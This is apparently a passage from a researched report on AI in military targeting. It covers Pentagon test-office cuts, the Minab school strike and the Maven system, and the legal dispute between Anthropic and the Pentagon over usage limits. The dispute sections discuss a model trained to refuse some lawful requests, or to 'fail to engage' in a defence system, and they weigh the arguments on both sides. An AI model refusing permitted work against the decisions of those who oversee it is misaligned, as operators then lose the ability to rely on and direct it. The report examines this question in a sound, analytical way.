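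The memorandum also bars suppliers from materially modifying a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with a problem that civilian deployers often have, when a rented model changes after the assessment. The White House also ordered standardised test methods within 120 days and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Agencies submit the methods for review, then publish them "where appropriate", so the public may never see them.

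The rules for the recognition program depend on another document. A Biden administration memorandum set rules for national security AI other than autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and in Toh and Ayoub's reading, those rules seem to have covered software that identifies targets. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The replacement is supposed to match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include impact assessments and testing before deployment, so a close match would require someone to study the program's setting even though the program doesn't fire weapons.

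### Fewer testers, faster fielding

Toh and Ayoub mainly object that the Pentagon cut its testing capacity while speeding up AI adoption. In May 2025 Hegseth halved the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that oversees testing of major weapons in realistic conditions, and ended its contractor support. The order left 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, according to the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*. Toh and Ayoub count 268 weapons systems under the office's oversight, or about six per person if every post is filled and everyone works on oversight.

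A US Navy exercise off California shows what realistic tests can catch. The Navy had trouble coordinating drone boats that were built by one company and ran another company's autonomy software, and it halted operations for safety reasons. The software company, Anduril, said it later fixed the problem. Each firm could have tested its own product carefully and still missed a fault that appeared when the two products were used together at sea.

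The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter rules, but GAO's auditors reached a similar conclusion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. War on the Rocks adds that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The cuts may not explain every removal, since GAO mentions several factors.

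None of this proves that the cuts have caused any particular weapon to fail. The armed services still run their own tests, and the central office mainly checks whether those tests are realistic enough. But without that check, a service that wants to field a drone quickly has more freedom to test it only in clear weather. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon has also cut back its work on reducing civilian harm, so fewer people are left to ask about civilian sites such as the school in the valley.

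The Pentagon appears not to have answered Toh and Ayoub directly, but it has defended its policy. Hegseth's order was meant to remove "non-statutory or redundant functions" and, as the Stimson Center notes, to save $300 million. NDTV reports that when Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, an official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply doesn't address how well anyone has tested the information that person relies on.

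According to KJZZ, the Pentagon also agreed with GAO's October recommendations, which included addressing the staff shortage in its responsible AI division. The division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

Project Agincourt, the Pentagon team setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, has a better approach. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that the Pentagon would decide which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* adds that they want commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose different systems for their different needs. This approach takes account of the setting, and the Pentagon could learn more from a hard exercise with real troops than from a tidy trial at a range.

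The timetable is short, though. The new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Evidence from combat also comes after people have been exposed to the weapon's mistakes, and some mistakes leave no trace. The brigade would find out that a burning truck had been full of beet, but might never learn how many launchers the program had missed in the snow.

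## How are civilians mapped in armed conflict?

The grid for the invented valley had an entry for a school that serves as a shelter. That entry protects the people inside only if it is still correct on the day of an attack and the staff who choose targets have seen it. Armed forces therefore record where civilians live, study and get medical care, and try to estimate how an attack would affect them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab. According to US officials, the main American targeting database still listed the building as part of a naval base.

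### The legal duties

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A naval storehouse that becomes a school loses that status, even if a database still lists it as a storehouse. If it is unclear whether a place that normally serves civilians is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

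Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57 adds a duty of precaution. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce the danger to civilians, and take constant care during the operation. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a patrol under fire can check much less than planners who choose a building as a target weeks ahead.

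The US has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that lawyers widely regard these provisions as customary law. American practice also accepts attacks based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Whether a mistaken belief was reasonable depends largely on how carefully the staff checked.

### The tools

A no-strike list names schools, hospitals, mosques and other places that forces may not attack. It covers only fixed sites. On 1 September 2026 an explosion at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak killed five people. In a letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), more than 70 Democratic lawmakers cite a newspaper report that US aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. The Pentagon had not acknowledged responsibility. A no-strike list would not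 include a temporary gathering such as a wedding, so staff also have to watch a target area and record when people gather there, which planners call its pattern of life.

With this information, staff can estimate how many civilians a particular weapon would harm at a particular hour. Suppose that 200 people sleep in the valley's school, 20 stay there during the day, and a bomb would kill half of those inside:

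at night: 200 × 0.5 = 100 deaths

by day: 20 × 0.5 = 10 deaths

if the records list the school as an empty barracks: 0 × 0.5 = 0 deaths

A better model of the blast would improve only the 0.5. The estimate therefore can't correct a mistake about what the building is, and it will be reassuring if the building has been misidentified.

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the attack. In the second phase, target development, staff must confirm that a proposed target is lawful. Just Security interprets the doctrine as requiring current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so staff cannot simply accept a label from a database. An optional step, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Advisers on the civilian environment can also question a target, but only if they are consulted.

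### The 2022 plan and the cuts

The Pentagon had no standard framework for this work until 2022, when it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. The news organisation ProPublica traces the plan to a series of disasters, including a 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz that killed 42 people and a 2021 strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine relatives. Under the plan, staff were to map the civilian presence in an area before an attack, investigate reports of harm afterwards, and use the lessons in training.

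About 200 people worked on the plan. Roughly 30 of them were at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon, and others joined the staffs of regional and special operations commands. Critics said that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw positive effects from the programme.

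Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of it. The reported figures differ:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole programme | About 200 people | About 90 per cent gone, according to former staff who spoke to ProPublica |
| Center of Excellence | About 30 | Seven, according to the lawmakers' letter; Military Times, citing Politico, reports a cut of about 90 per cent, which would leave three |
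| Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East | 10, or "over 10" in the letter | One; ProPublica adds that "a handful" of posts came back for the Iran campaign |

Some of these differences may come from counting in different months, or from counting only full-time staff. ProPublica describes the programme collapsing in early 2025, whereas Military Times reports that the cuts to the Center and Central Command came in February 2026. According to all the accounts, very few specialists remained when the war began.

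### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The school had its own website, and according to satellite analysis described by Just Security, a fence was put up, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt between 2013 and 2016.

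At about 9:40 on the morning of the attack, staff at the school learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children, as Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) recounts. One father collected his 10-year-old son, left for a supermarket and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Many other parents had half an hour or less between the call and the strike. Accounts differ on the exact time of the strike and on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

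The conflict monitoring group Airwars (2026) spent months checking the names of the dead against independent sources. Its count is the most reliable, though the others are close:

| Source | Deaths | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars | At least 157, all identified by name | 123, all aged 13 or younger |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 students |
| Iranian state media, March 2026 | 168 | No separate figure |
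| US lawmakers' letter, October 2026 | 175 reported | 120 |

Iran's government used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, which is a reason to be careful with official figures. But the prosecutor lowered the earlier total of 168, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156 people on the prosecutor's list. Airwars also counts at least 95 wounded.

### What outsiders know

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Much of the public account comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026, for which more than two dozen current and former officials spoke. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises it at length. The evidence for the main claims varies:

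| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The building was a working school, separated from the base years before | Satellite images, public maps and the school's website |
| The missiles hit what they were aimed at | Separate analyses by Human Rights Watch and a UN mission |
| American forces fired them | Missile fragments, video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base, and reports of a preliminary military finding |
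| An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database | Anonymous officials, to Bloomberg and Associated Press |
| Staff expected the targeting software to notice old data | Anonymous officials, to Bloomberg |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials, to Bloomberg |

Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided, and had not gone astray. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible.

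The claims in the last three rows are plausible, and two dozen sources is a lot, but people who leak from an inquiry may want to protect their own office, or to blame software or budget cuts they already disliked. The account of the 2019 note is the best supported of the three because an official described it separately to Associated Press, although the two news organisations may have spoken to the same person.

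### The UN finding and the American response

On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission considered the failure to update intelligence and verify the target worse than negligence. In its view, American forces acted recklessly because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The finding is not legally binding.

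Just Security's article, written months earlier, expressed more doubt about a war crime. It argued that the failure to verify the target was hard to reconcile with Article 57, but that the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. Nobody involved in the targeting appeared to have known that the building was a school. It described a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, because the charge doesn't require intent to hit a school. The two assessments differ mainly on what the planners knew about the risk, and the unpublished inquiry probably contains the best evidence on that.

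The mission also reported that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, without adequately verifying it. In The Free Press Journal's account, the officials Bloomberg cited did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true if planners had an old record of a naval base and a new report of an officer there. In that case, they would have failed to check either one.

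President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July said that no one would ever be able to say what happened. A White House spokesperson responded to the UN report by accusing the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported by Hindustan Times. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

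### Old data, haste, cuts or software?

Old data is the best-supported explanation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a central target database, built in the 1980s, that still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, and neither was the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note.

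An old record can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

But missing connections between databases may not be the only problem. Targeting staff reportedly used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Those images would date from around 2019, yet commercial images from 2018 already showed bright paint and a football field. Either the military's images were older than reported, or they were too poor to show these details, or somebody looked at the school and did not recognise it. Connecting databases would not fix any of these problems.

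Haste partly explains why nobody caught the error in February. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The collapse of negotiations shortly before the war left only days to assess and approve them, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. But haste doesn't explain why staff reviewed the building several times over the previous seven years without updating the database, as The Decoder reports. Washington was also partly responsible for the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets in a war of choice is different from responding quickly to an attack.

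The effect of the staff cuts is harder to assess. Review by a civilian harm specialist was not mandatory, so even a full team might never have seen this target. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work updating no-strike lists. But Bryant also said that people already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, before the cuts. Bryant lost his job in the cuts and has since criticised the administration's defence policies, so his admission that the problem was older is more convincing than if he had only blamed the cuts.

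Some rough arithmetic shows how the cuts and the haste could have made each other worse. Suppose that specialists had to look at 1,000 targets in three 12-hour days:

one specialist: 36 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2 minutes per target

ten specialists: 360 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 22 minutes per target

Twenty-two minutes is enough time to look at a recent image and a public map, but two minutes probably isn't. Former staff told ProPublica that under the 2022 plan they would have started mapping Iran's civilian environment months in advance. Ten people working eight hours a day for 60 days would have had almost five hours for each target, assuming they could guess the target list.

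### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff find, rank and approve targets. Military Times reports that it includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The school site was still labelled as military, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no indication its software was the cause. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality.

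Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. Maven may have done everything in its contract while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform, much as the caseworker in the benefits office took "no evidence missing" to mean that the documents were genuine. In its reply, Palantir said who was responsible for the data, but not whether it knew what users expected or whether it corrected them.

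Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, according to Military Times. They have a good case about the wrong label, since people failed to change it, and no published evidence suggests that Maven chose the school without human approval. But Maven cut hours of work to minutes, which made it practical to approve 1,000 targets in days. A slower process might have left the school off the first day's list, though it might also have approved the same building a week later.

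Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, suggested to Military Times that the main problem was how close the base was to the school. He had no inside knowledge, and the UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which counts against his explanation.

The evidence is consistent with a wrong record being the original cause, and with haste, the absence of specialists and misplaced trust in software each removing a chance to catch the mistake. We cannot tell how much each of these three contributed without the inquiry.

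### Which check would have caught it?

Several people reviewed the target, including intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If every reviewer starts from the same record, adding another reviewer does little good. The useful checks are those that bring in information from elsewhere:

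| Check | Would it probably have worked? |
| --- | --- |
| Legal review | No, if the lawyer relied on the same label |
| Damage estimate | No, if staff counted nobody in a supposed naval building |
| No-strike list | Only if the school was on it, which is not publicly known |
| Date of the underlying images | Yes, if old images blocked approval until new ones arrived |
| Comparison with public maps | Yes, because maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013 |
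| Watching the site on a school morning | Yes, because hundreds of children arrived there |

The date check belongs in the inventory of data sources, and it has to use the date of the image rather than the date someone last opened the record. Otherwise, one of the careless reviews of the Minab building would have made its record look up to date.

Comparing targets with public maps is probably the best check for a staff in a hurry. Suppose software compares 1,000 target coordinates with a public map and finds 50 within 100 metres of a school or hospital. If an analyst needs half an hour to examine each, the review takes 25 hours of work, which three people could finish in a day. NDTV reports that several targeting experts have proposed automated checks of this kind.

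Maps have mistakes, and an enemy could mark a missile store as a school. A match shouldn't remove a target automatically, but it should lead a person to check a recent image. Watching the site would give stronger evidence and also show when the building is empty. No force could watch 1,000 places for long, so it could watch only the 50 that the map comparison found.

A correct label would have stopped planners from aiming at the school, but a missile aimed at a building less than 100 yards away could still have endangered the children. Planners would still have needed a careful damage estimate for the base next door, and could then have considered a smaller weapon or an attack at night.

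### Changes since the strike

Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify it. This addresses the gap officials described to Bloomberg. But no published test shows how many outdated records the new functions find, and staff who already expected too much of Maven may now trust it even more. Central Command could test both the functions and the staff's reliance on them by planting outdated records in an exercise.

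The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April has new material on civilian harm. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine proposes using AI to compare data from several sources and close gaps in intelligence, and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The warning is sensible but wouldn't have been enough at Minab, where people oversaw the output and believed the same wrong label. The doctrine also says AI is expected to speed up operations, which would leave reviewers with less time unless commanders protect it.

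A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from a multiyear process, so Minab may have had little influence on it. The document is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires target vetting or a civilian harm review, either of which would matter more than another warning about AI.

In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. That month, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

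Members of Congress have asked about Maven's role since March, when 46 Senate Democrats and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon. Senators have also proposed restrictions on how the Pentagon develops and uses AI. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) found in July that these efforts still had important gaps.

The Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill would require the release of the Minab findings and other investigations into civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If they fail to agree, the next Congress may take it up. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that Democrats, who have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, will control both chambers.

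The House version is weaker. It would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the investigation to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee, which would not have to publish it. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon officially said it was still going on.

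## Where do civil and military settings differ?

Civil and military settings differ in secrecy. American regulators have published Waymo's account of its closed-lane incidents, including the number of cars and a description of the fault, while the Pentagon still has not released its inquiry nine months after missiles hit the school in Minab. The settings also differ in the law, the purpose of the system, the adversary, the people exposed, the pace and the feedback after errors. Each difference changes what an analyst has to do.

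### Law and purpose

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is each member state's own responsibility and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who owns it. If the supplier of the valley's recognition program sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply. If the supplier also sells it to a police force for finding stolen lorries, or the army lends it to a flood rescue service, the Act covers the program for that purpose. Coming under the Act does not by itself make a system high-risk. An analyst in Europe therefore has to record each purpose separately before working out which duties apply. For the purely military use, the analyst works from the law of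 armed conflict, weapons reviews and the defence ministry's rules.

The purpose also changes the list of losses at the start of a hazard analysis. At the water plant, "people become ill" could cover everyone in the town. For a weapon, "people are hurt" would list the intended effect as a failure, so the brigade's staff have to specify whose injuries count as losses: lorry drivers, the families in the school, their own soldiers, and enemy soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered.

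Failing to cause harm can also be a loss, because a launcher that the program misses may fire on the town. If the brigade makes the program stricter, it will mark fewer lorries but also fewer launchers. A hospital faces a similar trade-off with its triage assistant, but it can often send doubtful cases to a doctor. The brigade has less time to have someone check them when a launcher drives into a barn within five minutes.

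### An adversary who learns

An enemy will look for the conditions in which the recognition program works worst and then create them, as the fraud group does in the benefits office's threat model.

Suppose the program misses 2 per cent of launchers in the open and 50 per cent of those under a certain kind of netting. At first, one launcher in six has the netting:

(5/6 × 2 per cent) + (1/6 × 50 per cent) = 10 per cent missed

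Once the enemy discovers the weakness and covers every launcher, the unchanged program misses 50 per cent of them. For a military system, the analyst should therefore report both the average result and the worst result that an enemy could cause with little effort.

Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that engineers have already proved many useful methods in cars, factories and energy networks, but still need to test them under jamming and attack, which the civilian designers never had to anticipate. The paper comes from fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers to do some of this work, so the institute has an interest in that conclusion. But the netting example suggests that this gap in testing is real.

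### People, pace and feedback

AI systems often affect people who never agreed to it. A pedestrian never consented to share the street with a robotaxi, and a claimant cannot easily refuse a fraud score, but both can complain, go to court and vote. A family on the enemy's side of the river has none of these options against the brigade, and the brigade can't consult them without revealing its plans. Someone else has to represent them. This could be a displaced resident who knows the streets, an aid organisation that reports where its clinics are, or a civilian harm specialist with the authority to hold back a target.

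The pace of change also differs. Sofia and colleagues describe a mismatch between military hardware, which governments buy over decades, and the software on it, which has to change within days or hours. If a full assessment of the recognition program takes ten weeks and the supplier releases a new version every two weeks, the program will be five versions ahead by the time the assessors finish. A hospital can usually stay on the old version while it waits, but a brigade whose enemy has just started hiding launchers under netting may miss some every day. The brigade needs a short, fixed set of tests, including snow, lorries and decoys, that staff can run on every version in an hour or two, with the full assessment kept for larger changes.

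Feedback is probably the most underrated difference. A patient who gets a wrong priority may come back sicker, and a claimant who loses a payment will often appeal. Armed forces frequently cannot visit the place they hit. Suppose the brigade attacks 100 vehicles that the program marked, 10 of which were lorries, and can inspect only the 20 wrecks on ground it holds:

inspected: 1 lorry in 20 = 5 per cent wrong

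not inspected: 9 lorries in 80 ≈ 11 per cent wrong

The brigade would record an error rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. The gap arises because the drones had clearer views over the brigade's own ground, so the cases the brigade can check are also the easier ones. An analyst should report the error rate together with the number of strikes staff could verify, and treat unverified strikes as unknown rather than correct.

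### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Waymo's cars pull over when conditions fall outside their operating limits, and the triage assistant withholds its suggestion when the vital signs are too old. Designers who choose such safeguards assume that doing nothing is fairly safe.

In combat, switching off an AI system in unfamiliar conditions may not be the safe choice. Suppose an automated defence normally stops nine out of ten rockets fired at the brigade's base, but would stop only six in heavy snow and jamming, which are outside its tested range. If it switched itself off in those conditions, all ten rockets would hit the base instead of four. An automatic stop also gives the enemy a way to disable the defence, since anyone with a jammer could create the conditions that trigger it.

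Continuing to operate can also kill people. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The danger depends on what else is in the sky, so commanders can limit the surroundings instead of the machine. If they close the airspace over the base to their own aircraft, the defence can keep firing at much less risk.

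Some weapons should still stop. An armed drone that is searching the valley can fly home, and the main cost is that some launchers escape. Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it can reach safety by stopping and "fail-operational" if it has to keep working after a fault. Both kinds exist in both sectors, as these illustrative cases show:

| System | If it stops | A better response outside its range |
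| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage assistant | A nurse decides without it | Stop |
| Armed drone searching for launchers | Some launchers escape | Stop and fly home |
| Robotaxi on a freeway with no shoulder | Other vehicles may crash into it or each other | Slow down and continue to the next exit |
| Hospital ventilator | The patient may die within minutes | Switch to a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm |
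| Chlorine control at a water plant | The town gets untreated water or none | Hold a preset dose and call the operator |
| Missile defence of a base | Every missile gets through | Continue with simpler rules in closed airspace |

The last four responses are examples of graceful degradation, in which a system switches to a simpler mode that keeps its most important function. The simpler mode needs its own tests and written limits because it will run only when conditions are already bad. A team that has spent a year testing the main system may never have tried the simpler mode in snow.

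### Who can see the environment?

In military settings, secrecy limits who can do the analysis. Anthropic supplies American defence and intelligence agencies with Claude Gov, a version of its language model, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitoring tool gives them. It also cannot alter or shut down a model after deployment.

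A developer in this position doesn't know whether officers are using its model to transliterate archives or to rank targets. It may not learn about errors either. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had received only positive feedback from government customers. Claude may have worked well, or complaints may have been classified and never reached Anthropic.

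The Pentagon, by contrast, knows how it will use a model but not how the model works internally. Huamani (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. It can still test how they behave. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, it and the cloud companies give the model realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of people and with set baselines. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

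Müller and colleagues argue that integrators, who work between the developer and the military user, form a distinct layer of responsibility that most people overlook. A systems engineer usually coordinates other engineers, but an integrator has to understand both the developers and the officers or politicians who will use the system, two groups that may know very little about each other.

Their example of integration done well is the aircraft carrier. Ships and aircraft already worked separately, but making them work together was difficult. A plane first took off from a stationary ship in 1910, but no pilot landed on a moving one until 1917, and that pilot died attempting it again five days later. Regular landings needed further inventions such as arrestor gear, weighted ropes that catch an aircraft and slow it down.

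Müller and colleagues want integrators to take part from the first discussions, when they can warn buyers about unrealistic ideas and tell developers what the system is for, and to stay involved in testing, training, maintenance and plans for an emergency shutdown. The paper is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but the argument applies at least as well to targeting. Before the Minab strike, some staff expected the Maven software to detect old intelligence, but its supplier did not regard that as its job. Integrators should find out what users believe about a system.

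Naming an integrator as a third responsible party is risky because the other two can then blame it. The integrator also has a commercial reason to assure both sides that everything is fine. A contract could reduce this problem by stating what the integrator must pass on. For example, the integrator could tell the developer that the model confuses two common surnames in transliterated text, without revealing whose names they were or why anyone was looking for them.

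### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

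By the court's account, Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day.

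Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Amodei was criticising a competitor during a dispute, but any technical layer faces the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for phishing. A filter that checks a single prompt about lorries on a road may be unable to tell whether the user is counting traffic or choosing targets.

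Other suppliers now have a strong incentive to accept the government's terms. NSPM-11 contains a rule on ending contracts with companies that do not conform.

### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the wording of the laws led to opposite results:

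| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the motive have to be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

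In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government gave its reasons in a single four-page memo, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A day after the formal designation, the government's negotiator had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

The majority in Washington saw a dispute over a contract term, not retaliation. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that its motives did not matter under this law. The relevant fact was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a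 "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The missile defence example raises the same problem, but there the cause is snow rather than the supplier's training.

The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic could enforce its Pentagon usage policy by technical means. Lin found that it could not, while the majority in Washington thought it could do so through training. Both may be partly right. Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon already runs, but it could train the next one to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it, which should catch an obvious refusal, though perhaps not a rare one. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box". That is a good reason to test every supplier's model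 thoroughly, but a weaker reason to exclude one supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as reported by Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to predict from.

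For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In California, Anthropic won a permanent injunction. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there when it compared the two rulings.

### Who should set the limits?

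Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and the ways they fail. Anthropic did not think Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

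The Pentagon's case rests on responsibility. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a defence secretary, and a court-martial can try a commander, but none of them can do much about a company's terms of service. Limits that look clear in a contract can also cause delay in an operation. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but even one call to request an exception would be a serious problem with rockets in the air.

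Both arguments are strong, partly because they answer different questions. The first is whether a model can do a job reliably, and the developer has much of the evidence on that. The second is whether to accept the remaining risk, which is a decision for people who answer to the public. Permitting "any lawful use" does not settle the first question. The brigade could lawfully attack a rocket launcher in the snow, but it would still be reckless to rely on a program that had not been trained or tested on snowy conditions.

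Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is close to an operational design domain, and better models or tests could make it unnecessary. Its limit on surveillance, however, is partly a judgement about what a democracy should permit, and a software company has no special authority on that question. One argument for this limit is that secret surveillance is the use for which voters are least able to hold a government to account.

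Under a workable division of responsibility, the developer would state in writing what it has tested and where the model fails, much as EU law requires for civilian high-risk systems. The Pentagon could then go beyond those limits if a named official recorded the reasons. The developer would lose its veto, but the Pentagon could no longer claim that nobody had warned it. A company that objects to a use on principle would not be satisfied by this, but it can decline the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

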